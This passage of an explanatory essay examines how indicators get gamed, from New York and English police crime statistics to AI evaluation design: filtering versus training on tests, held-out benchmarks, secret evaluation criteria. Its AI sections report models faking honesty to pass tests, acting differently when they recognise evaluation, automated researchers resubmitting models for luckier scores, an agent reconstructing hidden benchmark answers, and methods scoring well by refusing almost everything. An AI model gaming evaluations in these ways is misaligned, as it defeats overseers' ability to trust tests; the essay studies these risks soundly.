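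Their most striking counter-evidence comes from hospitals. Emergency visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while police reported that assaults had fallen by nearly half. Visits for firearm assaults rose from 224 to 514. But New York had more than 600 murders in 1999, most of them shootings, and many other people survived being shot. The count of 224 must therefore have missed most shooting victims, and better record-keeping could explain much of the later rise. The hospital data give reason to doubt the police figures for assault, but they don't reliably measure the error.

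Between 2000 and 2009 felony assaults fell by 42% and misdemeanour assaults by only 9%, while burglaries fell by 41% and criminal trespass rose by 71%. Officers could have produced this pattern by moving crimes into lesser categories, but it could also have arisen because serious crime fell faster than minor crime and police made more arrests for trespass.

### The case that the pressure saved lives

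The Manhattan Institute's defence allows for some inaccurate reports. The institute argues that a department which sends officers wherever the data show crime has a strong interest in accurate data, and that New York invested heavily in getting it. Auditors checked 47,510 reports in 2009, up from 29,277 in 1999, and the misclassification rate they found fell from 4.4% in 2000 to 1.5% in 2009. The department confirmed 11 cases of deliberate misreporting between 2002 and early 2010, and four commanders lost their commands. A federal survey on whether people had been victims of crime also agreed more closely with police data after CompStat began.

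These audits were better than those of other large departments, according to two academics who compared them in 2005. But the auditors worked for the commissioner whose figures they checked.

In a later article, the Manhattan Institute (2014) points to Bratton's return as commissioner that year. If his predecessor's figures had been largely fake and Bratton had stopped the manipulation, recorded crime should have jumped as hidden crimes reappeared. Instead, felonies fell by another 4%. This makes a large fake decline less likely, though it can't rule out manipulation that continued at the same rate.

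The article also claims that CompStat saved thousands of lives. New York had about 1,700 fewer murders a year, so even if CompStat deserved only a tenth of the credit, it would have saved about 170 lives annually, which adds up to thousands over time. Zimring is more cautious and rates CompStat only "probably effective", because nobody can separate its contribution from other causes. Roughly half of New York's decline matched a national one. He attributes much of the rest to policing, but the city also hired thousands of officers and concentrated them where crime was highest.

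### The 2013 review

In January 2011, after officer Adrian Schoolcraft's secret recordings embarrassed the NYPD, Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed a committee of three former federal prosecutors to review the department's audits. The review was supposed to take three to six months, but the report came out in July 2013. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) gives the department's published figures for the changes in crime from 2009 to 2010, along with the committee's estimates after correcting for misclassified reports.

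| Crime | Published change | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

Every correction made the department look worse, but none changed whether a figure had risen or fallen. The committee estimated that police had missed 619 felony assaults in 2009, when they recorded more than 16,000, and 782 in 2010. The official count was only about 4% or 5% too low in each year, but because the error grew slightly, the published increase was little more than half the corrected one.

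Morganteen (2013) reports that the committee called the audit programme "robust" and "professional" but recommended a formal system of external review. The committee also warned that serious errors persisted in some precincts despite supervisors' checks, which at worst meant that supervisors were complicit. The committee's corrections probably understate the problem, because they are based on misclassified reports and so omit victims whose complaints officers never wrote down.

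### Crime recording in England and Wales

The Police and Crime Commissioner for Northumbria's *Audit of Crime Recording Standards* (2014) outlines the Home Office Counting Rules, which set which crimes all police forces in England and Wales should record. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics quality mark from police-recorded crime figures, after a parliamentary committee heard evidence that forces were under-recording crime. That November the police inspectorate estimated that forces failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The failure rate was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences.

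Targets cannot explain all of this. The government had abolished national police targets in 2010, though some forces kept their own. The inspectors also blamed poor training and supervision. An indicator may therefore remain unreliable after the reward that helped distort it is removed.

After police figures lost the quality mark, the public still had a large household survey that had recorded people's experiences of crime since the early 1980s. The survey includes crimes that victims never report, and police performance does not affect its answers. Its estimates also showed that common crimes such as burglary and car theft had fallen greatly since the mid-1990s, so the evidence for the long decline did not depend on police records.

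The survey became even more useful once forces improved their recording. If police go from recording 67% of reported violence to recording 95%, the official count rises by 42% even if the number of assaults stays the same. Recorded violence more than doubled after 2014, partly because of better recording and new offences, while the survey showed no comparable increase. Someone with only the police figures might have concluded that England was becoming far more violent.

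By 2025, later inspections had estimated that police were recording more than 90% of the crimes reported to them, but police figures still lacked the quality mark. The survey also has weaknesses, as it cannot include murder victims, leaves out people in prisons and care homes, and has had a lower response rate since the pandemic.

### New York and Washington in 2025 and 2026

Crime figures can also be distorted without cheating, as New York's recent figures show. Vital City's *Why the actual state of crime might be worse than initially trumpeted* (2026), by a retired deputy inspector, compared 95 monthly totals from 2018 to November 2025 with later versions. Every total had risen, by an average of 2.7% overall and 4.7% under Commissioner Jessica Tisch. Many revisions are innocent. A hospital may find that an assault victim has a broken jaw, which makes the crime a felony, or a victim may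 die weeks after a shooting.

When the department announces a month's crime total, it compares the first count with the revised count for the same month a year earlier. Suppose 1,000 crimes occur in each of the two months and revisions eventually add 4.7% to the first count. The later month's first count is 955, so the police commissioner can announce a 4.5% fall although the number of crimes hasn't changed.

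Lane (2026), in *Crime is mostly down in NYC*, found that a reported 3.4% fall in major crime in the second quarter of 2025 shrank to 0.5% after the audits. Subway crime in the first half of the year, which officials had said was falling, had actually risen by about 1.5%. The count of shootings did not change.

Larger revisions could mean that officers are misclassifying more crimes or that auditors are catching more of their mistakes. In March 2025 the department removed a transit captain accused of having subordinates reclassify complaints, but it said the altered reports hardly affected his district's total. It also says hundreds of officials check its crime reports. Eterno praises Tisch's oversight but still wants an outside auditor.

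The dispute continued in September 2026, when City Council members questioned the data behind the reported declines (Tissera, *NYC Council probes NYPD stats*, 2026). In October the department reported the fewest shooting victims on record for the first nine months of a year (Police1, *NYPD data shows record-low numbers of shooting victims in first 9 months*, 2026). This record low is fairly credible even to someone who distrusts the other figures, because shootings are harder to hide and revisions had left their count unchanged the year before.

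Controls failed more badly in Washington, D.C. In July 2026 the city's inspector general found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in how police recorded crime between 2015 and 2025, but reported no fraud or intent, according to AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026). The inspector general traced part of the problem to 2013, when the department dissolved an independent unit that reviewed its statistics. A congressional committee had accused the former chief of pressing commanders to manipulate the data. Homicides fell from 274 in 2023 to 128 in 2025, according to SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy*, so violence probably did decline even though the police records were unreliable.

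### How both sides can be right

The two sides mostly disagree about different quantities. With the earlier formula for hate crimes, $R = N \times p$ (crimes committed times the share recorded), the change between two years is

$$\frac{R_1}{R_0} = \frac{N_1}{N_0} \times \frac{p_1}{p_0} .$$

Suppose recorded crime falls by 80% over twenty years while $p$ falls from 95% to 75%. That would be a scandal, but crime would still have fallen by about 75%. To fake the whole decline, police would have to reduce $p$ from 95% to 19%, and victims, insurers and coroners would surely notice. Over a single year, though, reducing $p$ from 90% to 87% is enough to make recorded crime fall by 3.3% when actual crime hasn't changed.

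New York's long decline in crime was therefore real, but its annual changes were often too small to trust. Using the figures to hold police accountable made them less reliable, though still useful. Under CompStat, commanders' careers depended on changes over weeks and months, which were the least reliable part of the data. A department could reduce this problem by judging commanders over several years and waiting for the audited figures.

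This conclusion is strongest for murder and car theft, for which outside records exist. It is weaker for felony assault, because whether an assault is recorded as a felony or a lesser offence depends on how an officer describes the injury. Zimring's comparisons mostly cover the crimes that are hardest to hide, so the figures for other crimes could be considerably less reliable.

### Indicators without a body count

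The long trend in crime remained informative because $p$ was fairly high and outsiders could put bounds on how much it might have changed. Many moral progress indicators have no body count or victim survey to check them against. If the authorities learn of only 5% of forced labour, they could halve the recorded number by overlooking half of the cases they now find, and hardly anyone would notice because 95% of victims were already missing from the records. With an indicator like this, even a very large change over many years may be no evidence of a change in $N$.

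Where no anchor exists, a government can sometimes create one. For forced labour in brick kilns, it could fund a household survey of former workers, or have hospitals record deaths and serious injuries at kilns. These would capture only part of the abuse, just as homicide is only part of crime, but kiln owners would find it harder to relabel a death than a debt. Like audit questions, the anchor should be in place for several years before anyone's pay depends on the main indicator.

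Some wrongs leave no such record. Animals cannot answer a survey, and a person manipulated by an AI system may not know it. In those cases, a fall in complaints is very weak evidence of improvement, and even weaker once someone's career depends on the number. Tying pay to the number might still improve conduct, but no one could tell from the number whether it had.

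## Whether AI developers can use an indicator to check but not to train

When a rewarded number no longer shows whether conduct has improved, people can keep a second number, attach no reward to it, and read it only to learn what is happening. This is diagnostic use. AI developers can do something similar by leaving an indicator out of training and consulting it only once a model is finished. Supporters expect this to keep the indicator informative. Sceptics point out that a developer who discards every model with a bad score is still selecting for the score, so the check is also a form of accountability use.

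### One school test for two purposes

Schools faced a similar choice earlier. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (2013), the economist Derek Neal argued that a single test cannot both measure achievement and give teachers good incentives, because the features that make it a good measure also make it easy to coach for.

To compare one year's scores with another's, testing agencies often repeat a fifth or more of the previous year's questions, and they try to choose ones that resemble the test as a whole. They also favour styles of question that gave consistent results in trials. These practices make scores more comparable, but they also make it easier for teachers to work out what to practise.

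Neal found a likely example in the exam for American accountants. The pass rate for its section on regulation rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010. In 2011 the organisers changed the section's computer format but made no significant change to its content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth before partly recovering in 2012. The higher pass rate may have meant that candidates were better prepared, as the organisers maintained, but much of the preparation was apparently for the format.

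He proposes two tests. A conventional test with low stakes would track achievement over time. The other would set incentives, and its questions and formats would change every year without a trial beforehand. The incentive test could not show whether pupils had improved since last year, but it could rank the pupils who took it together. A school district could then reward teachers whose pupils outranked pupils elsewhere who had started at the same level. An individual pupil's rank would be less reliable than on a conventional test, but averaging over many pupils would remove much of the error.

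Neal presents this as a research agenda, so it has no track record. It also only partly suits moral indicators, because ranking governments can show which one treats workers best but not whether any has improved. First place might go to the country that deteriorated least. All the evidence of progress would have to come from the measure that carries no rewards.

Neal's distinction between screening people and giving them continuing incentives resembles the difference between filtering AI models and training them. Applicants to American graduate schools spend time and money learning tricks for the entrance exam. If strong applicants learn the tricks as easily as weak ones, the exam still ranks them correctly. Coaching does more harm in a school, where it takes up lessons all year. The tricks might not be equally easy for all AI models. A model that is good at concealing its aims could pass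 a moral test more easily than an honest one that admits its doubts.

### Filtering compared with training

Some AI safety researchers argue that using a test to filter finished models is different in kind from training on it. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend, and that aligned models pass a test 90% of the time while misaligned models fail it 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones will pass, and so will 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who picks methods at random and keeps the first model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one.

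Suppose the developer puts the test into training, so that a model loses reward for failing it. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, training will probably produce that change, and nearly every model will pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned may then stay near 10%. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but this one is less certain because it depends on which changes training produces.

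Bayes' rule covers both cases. If $A$ means that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} .$$

The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how well the test separates aligned models from misaligned ones. For the test above, the ratio is 9 when the developer uses the test only as a filter, and 1 when every model has learned to pass. The table also gives the average number of training runs needed to produce a model that passes. For the weak test, the assumed pass rates are 90% for aligned models and 45% for misaligned ones.

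| Use of the test | Aligned models overall | Likelihood ratio | Aligned models among those that pass | Runs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good test as a filter | 10% | 9 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two independent good tests as filters | 10% | 81 | 90% | 11 |
| A weak test as a filter, with few aligned models | 1% | 2 | 2% | 2.2 |
| One good test in training | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |

Two independent tests do very well here, but independence is as hard to achieve for tests as for the indicators in a basket. If the same misaligned models passed both tests, the second would add little. The weak test shows that filtering cannot make up for having hardly any methods that work.

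### Failures in common and repeated attempts

The calculation assumes that each method succeeds or fails independently. But the same few research groups devise most methods, often from the same ideas, so the methods may all fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the developer's methods work and a 50% chance that none do. The average share of methods that work is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a model that passes after ten others have failed has only a 19% chance, because ten failures suggest that no method works and that the eleventh model passed by luck.

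Developers also choose methods by looking at which models scored well and trying something similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the result adaptive overfitting. Each evaluation gives developers some information about the benchmark, and their later choices gradually fit the model to it even though the benchmark never enters the training data. Learning which methods to abandon is probably the best use of an expensive failure, but every lesson developers take from the test also makes the next model a little more likely to pass for the wrong reasons.

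Repeating the test on one model is worse. If a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. If the developer counted only the best attempt, about 15% of passing models would be aligned, hardly more than the original 10%.

Training can affect an indicator even if developers don't train on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the share of the time OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during training meant to improve its capabilities. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Preliminary experiments have also found that training against one measure of misbehaviour can sometimes weaken another that the researchers kept out of training.

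### Proxies that do more good inside training

One drawback of keeping an indicator out of training is that the model never learns from it. Similarly, a school that left division untaught so that it could test pupils on an unfamiliar topic would learn something about them, but they would be worse at maths. Developers already train on many proxies for good behaviour, such as human ratings of answers, and people who favour using more of them argue that this is partly why today's models behave fairly well.

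Bayes' rule shows when training on the test is worthwhile. Suppose that it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40% and lowers the test's likelihood ratio from 9 to 2. Then 57% of the models that pass are aligned, compared with 50% when the test is used only as a filter, and the developer needs fewer runs. If training made the test uninformative, it would have to raise the share of aligned models above 50% to do better than the filter. So training on the test can be worthwhile even if it damages the test, though the developer would then know less about how good the model was.

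The benefit probably depends on when in training the test is used. Early on, becoming honest may be easier for a model than faking honesty, so a simple test could help then but be useless later, when the model is capable enough to pass it by faking honesty. The choice also depends on budget. A developer who can afford only one training run and uses the filter has an 82% chance of ending up with a model that fails, and may well release it anyway. That developer has more reason to use the proxy to train the model instead.

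Training on some proxies makes a model worse. If training penalises a model for every mistake it admits, an honest model with small faults loses more reward than a dishonest one that admits nothing. Training on a moral questionnaire could do similar harm by rewarding confident, modern-sounding answers over honest uncertainty. Developers can reduce the risk by working out which principle a bad answer violated and teaching the model that principle, instead of just penalising the answer. This seems more likely to improve the model's behaviour in cases the test doesn't cover, although a model can learn to recite a principle without following it.

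Supporters of training on proxies mostly agree that developers should still keep some proxies out of training. They disagree mainly about how many to keep out, and about whether training on a varied enough set could make genuinely good behaviour easier to learn than fooling every measure. Developers have more reason to train on what a moral indicator reveals than on what most tests reveal. If they know that a model is callous about prisoners, they should correct this, even if the question that revealed it can no longer serve as a check.

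### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested held-out measures under pressure from AI systems that did research to raise a score. In the first, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a much weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could.

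Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the automated researchers reached 0.97 on chat tasks. Their best method scored 0.94 on held-out maths tasks and 0.47 on held-out coding tasks. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. Someone who had seen only the chat scores might have thought the two methods were almost equally good. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement, though this was one trial with a simple scoring method.

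In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether automated researchers could make models safer. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery of users, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The copies proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a small open model, and saw the resulting scores on three to five safety benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but not the test questions.

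For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b} .$$

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The automated researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which stayed at zero if any benchmark score failed to improve. They also had to avoid a significant loss on three tests of general ability.

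They tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. The reported methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). On seven of the failures, 28 human researchers also submitted ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the winning automated score was probably somewhat too high because it was the highest of roughly 150 noisy results.

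Three further checks tested whether the improvements extended beyond the benchmarks on which the automated researchers were trying to raise scores. The first used a separate benchmark for each failure, hidden from the automated researchers. The second used Petri, an audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and holds a multi-turn conversation with the model under test. The third applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

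On the held-out benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect beyond the target benchmarks, this would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries. The methods also beat the original models in almost every Petri comparison, and the gains carried over to the larger models. This is good evidence that a group of safety benchmarks can guide the search for better training methods and still reflect real changes in behaviour, even after dozens or hundreds of attempts.

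### What the held-out measures could detect

The variety of the target benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), the team's winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two unseen benchmarks in the same group, the method closed only 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. It closed 69% on the official held-out benchmark, so a developer with only that benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the fix worked generally.

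The researchers repeated the experiment with disguised harmful requests, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero. Some methods got high scores by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests, but a separate check for excessive refusals caught these methods.

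Even in the main experiment, Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark for each failure to choose which one of the leading methods to test under Petri and on larger models. They recognised that this made the benchmark part of the selection process, and they treated Petri, which they had not used to make the choice, as the final test. The results for larger models are less independent where they come from the same held-out benchmark that was used to choose the method.

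Petri was not fully independent either. Its auditor and judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the automated researchers, and might share their blind spots. The held-out benchmarks and Petri were also meant to test the same kind of failure as the target benchmarks, in new settings. That is a sensible way to find out whether a fix generalises, but a model could pass and still be dishonest in ways nobody had chosen to test. For instance, the held-out test for lying under pressure would not detect a model that lies because somebody instructed it to.

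The check on general ability was also weak, as it could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall alone was small enough to be chance, but ten falls out of ten are as unlikely to be chance as ten improvements out of ten. Passing an imprecise test is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard does no harm.

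Some automated researchers also tried to cheat. A monitoring system found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in 26 the researcher had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. This is reassuring about these particular systems, which were not trying very hard to avoid detection, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined system could manipulate evaluations or overfit the held-out data.

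Raising the target scores also helped less after a certain point. The researchers ran Petri on four methods of different quality for each of two failures. For prompt injection, the median method reduced the audit's ten-point harm score by 6.2 points, and the method with the highest target score reduced it by 6.6. For deception, the median method did slightly better than the top one, though the difference could be due to chance. Four methods per failure are too few to establish a limit, but these results give little reason to insist on the highest score.

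Petri, which had been the study's final test, became the target in the last experiment because it was the best measure available. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The small difference is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results because Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the Petri score.

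None of these results can confirm that filtering raises the chance of alignment from 10% to 50%. That would require knowing which models really were aligned, but the study could only compare some measures with others. It also did not establish whether the gains would last through long training on other tasks. Another version of the study has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the findings better.

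### A rule for a moral indicator

ProgressGym's questionnaire would make a poor held-out measure because its questions are public and come from the same collection as the ones its algorithms train on. A developer could use it to guide development and hold out other measures. The rule below uses Chen and colleagues' three stages but limits what happens at each.

| Measure | Who sees the result | How often | Consequence |
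|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressGym's questionnaire | The training team | Whenever it likes | May guide development |
| Verdicts on concrete moral cases | An outside body, which tells the developer only "pass" or "fail" | Once per finished model, for at most three models | The developer discards a model that fails |
| Conduct in tasks that don't look like moral tests | The outside body, which publishes its findings | Once, on the model that passed | A serious problem blocks release, and the measure moves up a row |

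The developer should learn only whether a model passed, because detailed scores would show the training team which answers to change. The outside body should set the pass mark before it sees any results and should not rerun a test to get a better result. If a model fails, the developer should go back to an earlier stage and try a different method, not adjust the failed model until it passes. Evaluators working inside the company could check that it follows these rules and look for held-out questions in the training data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that such evaluators assess whether a developer's training setup undermines its safety measures.

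The developer cannot use the measure in the last row only for diagnosis, since there would be little point in discovering a serious moral fault and releasing the model anyway. But the measure becomes less useful once a developer changes a model in response to it. The outside body therefore has to replace it with a new measure, and the developer can then use what the old one revealed to train the next model.

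The limit of three models makes a pass less likely to be due to luck. If there is an even chance that none of the developer's methods work, as in the earlier example, a model that passes on the third attempt has a 44% chance of being aligned, compared with 19% for one that passes after ten failures. After three models have failed, the developer should look for better methods and the outside body should prepare new cases.

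Discarding every model that fails could be expensive. With the original figures, only 18% of models pass, so a developer with no limit on attempts would discard an average of 4.6 models for each one it kept. If each run cost $10 million, the discarded runs would cost an average of $46 million. With a limit of three attempts, the developer would have a 55% chance of having nothing to release. Requiring models to pass two independent tests would improve the result, but the developer would discard about ten models for each one it kept.

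Developers could cut the cost by repeating only the last phase of training, or by testing methods on small models first. The August study could include so many attempts because each took half an hour on one chip. But a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one, as the trial with Claude Sonnet 4 suggests, so developers would still need to test the final model.

All these figures also depend on how accurately the test separates good models from bad ones, which nobody knows for a moral indicator. Researchers could partly check this with ProgressGym's historical models. They could take a model with eighteenth-century values, train it to give modern answers to the questionnaire, and see whether the held-out measures still detect the older values in its conduct. If most such models passed, the measures would be too weak to use as a filter. This check would cover only moral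 mistakes that people now recognise, because nobody can deliberately build examples of mistakes they don't yet recognise.

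## Whether the criteria should be published or kept secret

Developers can prepare for a held-out measure once they know what is in it, so whoever runs one has to keep something secret. Critics object that it is unfair to judge people by a standard they cannot read, especially when judging their morals. Supporters of secrecy reply that people who can read the standard will do what it measures and neglect the rest. The two sides often disagree about different kinds of secrecy. An evaluator could hide the questions, the weights or the principles behind them, and hiding the principles is much harder to defend than hiding the questions.

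### A coin toss between two sets of weights

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when an employer gains from this uncertainty. In their model, the employer wants a worker to balance two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, but only he knows which. If the employer announces a fixed rate of pay for each task, he may put all his effort into the one that suits him. Offering him a choice of pay schemes doesn't solve this, because a scheme that pays extra for one task most attracts the worker who already finds that task easier.

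The alternative is a coin toss. The employer announces two formulas,

$$w = \alpha + \beta x_1 + k\beta x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad w = \alpha + \beta x_2 + k\beta x_1 ,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are measured performance on the two tasks and $k$ is less than 1. The worker finds out which formula applies only after he has done the work.

Suppose $k = 0$, so that only one task will count. The worker has ten hours, and a unit of output takes him 1 hour on the first task and 1.1 hours on the second. If he does only the first task, he is paid for 10 units or for none, an average of 5. If he produces equal amounts, he is paid for 4.76 units whichever task the coin selects. A risk-averse worker will accept the slightly lower average for certainty, but a worker who cares only about the average will still do only the first task.

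The employer also has to pay a risk-averse worker more to accept uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that announced weights do better if the worker has no private information, if he isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. Hidden weights do better if, for instance, one task is only slightly easier for the worker. A minister who could lose office over one bad figure is probably risk-averse enough for the coin toss to work. A large AI company that appears on dozens of leaderboards may not be, unless failing the test would block a release.

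### The evaluation game

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, make a case for secrecy that does not need risk aversion. Their evaluator wants AI models that do well on every task that matters to society, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know others from its own private tests. They play a game in three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will score models and how it will choose the tasks.
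2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

The developer wants a high score. The evaluator wants a high value of

$$U(\theta) = \sum_f \mu(f)\, f(\theta) ,$$

where $f(\theta)$ is the performance of model $\theta$ on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ is that task's share of everything that matters.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer picks a model that scores highest on the list, regardless of how it performs on other tasks. A model with a lower score might excel at an important task missing from the list. Society would then be better off with that model, but the developer has no reason to choose it. No fixed published list can therefore guarantee the best outcome, though the loss may be small if the skills that raise the listed scores also help with everything else.

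Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps its tasks secret and draws one at random. The developer then chooses the model with the highest expected score under its belief $\pi$ about which task will be drawn. That belief may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, so the evaluator benefits when the developer overestimates how much the evaluator knows. For example, a developer might know that its model encourages lonely users to drop their friends. Fixing this would not raise the model's score on a published list that omitted the problem, but if the list were secret, the developer might fix it in case the evaluator tested for it.

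Truong and colleagues put a limit on what society loses compared with the best possible model:

$$\text{loss} \le 4B \times \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \pi), \qquad \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \pi) = \tfrac12 \sum_f |\mu(f) - \pi(f)| .$$

$B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on the same task, so it is at most 1 if scores run from 0 to 1. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of weight that must move to turn the developer's belief into society's priorities. It is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't overlap.

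The reason for the limit is fairly simple. Let $\theta^*$ be the best model for society and $\theta_M$ the developer's choice. Since $\theta_M$ has the highest expected score under $\pi$, $\theta^*$ cannot beat it there, and so

$$U(\theta^*) - U(\theta_M) \le \sum_f \bigl(\mu(f) - \pi(f)\bigr)\bigl(f(\theta^*) - f(\theta_M)\bigr) \le 2B \times \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \pi) .$$

This is half the published limit, which comes from a looser argument, so the figures below are on the cautious side.

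Suppose five topics matter equally, but the developer is sure that one of them will never come up and gives the other four equal weight. The distance between the developer's weights and the true ones is 0.2, and the published limit on the loss is $0.8B$. The loss can never exceed $B$, so this limit guarantees little. Secrecy helps only if the developer expects a broad test, because a developer who expects a hidden moral test to resemble last year's questionnaire will prepare for that questionnaire.

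### How the secret gets out

A private benchmark can still leak information through its scores. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents get repeated feedback, one agent reconstructed hidden answers from its error scores over more than 400 submissions. The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine learning conference, were therefore too optimistic when they argued that private benchmarks make contamination "impossible by design" because a model cannot train on a test it has never seen.

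Publishing the tasks after use reveals much more. In the repeated version of the game, the developer starts with a belief that matches society's priorities and updates it as it sees which tasks the evaluator draws. After $m$ revealed tasks out of $N$ possible ones, it gives weight $m/(m+N)$ to what it has seen and $N/(m+N)$ to its original belief. The limit on the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} \le 4B \times \frac{m}{m+N} .$$

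With $N = 1{,}000$ and ten tasks a round, the limit is about $0.19B$ after five rounds and $0.67B$ after twenty. It reaches $B$ once the developer has seen a third of the tasks, and after that it guarantees nothing.

The evaluator can slow this down by using fewer tasks in each round, but then luck has a larger effect on the score. The figures below assume that a model's performance varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points.

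| Tasks per round | Standard error of one round's score | Limit on the loss after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | $0.08B$ |
| 4 | 15 points | $0.30B$ |
| 10 | 9.5 points | $0.67B$ |
| 20 | 6.7 points | No guarantee |

These limits depend on how firmly the developer holds its original belief, which counts as $N$ observations in the formula. If it counted as only 50, then after five rounds of ten tasks the developer would give half its weight to the tasks it had seen, and the guarantee would no longer hold. A company that watches a leaderboard closely might well learn this fast.

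### Adding new tasks

Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions. They built a pool of 400 tasks, but the simulated evaluator knew only the 90 that used just four of the skills. The simulated developer had a limited amount of skill to distribute, so improving one skill meant giving up some of another.

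Suppose, as a simplified case, that each task uses one of eight equally important skills, and that the squares of a model's skill levels can add up to at most 1. If four of the skills are published, a developer who prepares only for those sets each at 0.5 and leaves the rest at 0, for an average of 0.25 over all eight. Developing all eight equally would give about 0.35 on each, so preparing only for the published skills loses about 29% of the possible performance.

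In the simulation, publishing more of the evaluator's tasks did not remove this kind of loss, because those tasks all used the same four skills. A developer who faced a hidden random task came close to the best possible model only if it knew about most of the eight skills and had enough training tasks of its own. Keeping the task secret cannot make a developer prepare for a problem that neither the developer nor the evaluator has thought of.

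The researchers also simulated 200 rounds of testing. With a fixed pool of tasks, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. In another version, the evaluator looked for gaps in its test and, in each round, moved a share $\rho$ of the test's weight to tasks around a gap it had found. The loss rose at first but later declined, because the test became more representative and the developer's old observations became less useful.

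In the earlier example, replacing 10% of the test each round would cap the developer's useful observations at about $10/0.1 = 100$, so the leakage limit would level off at $0.36B$ instead of climbing past $B$. The worst combination in the simulation was publishing many tasks and updating them rarely, which is how many public benchmarks operate.

Choosing the right number of tasks is harder. At a slow rate of updating, a formula in the paper gives about 10 tasks per round, but 3 worked best in the simulation. At a faster rate, the formula gives 12 and the best number in the simulation was 34, though a wide range of numbers did almost equally well.

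The experiment included no real developers, so it shows that the theory is coherent but not that companies behave this way. The main practical obstacle is probably the supply of new tasks. HELM, a public benchmark suite from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### The case for publishing

John Rawls held that principles of justice should be able to serve as public rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, this condition has three parts. The principles must still work when everyone knows them and knows that others know them. People must be able to find out what the principles require. Others must be able to verify, at least roughly, how far people comply. Without this publicity, people cannot knowingly accept the constraints they live under, and they have little reason to trust that everyone else is doing their share.

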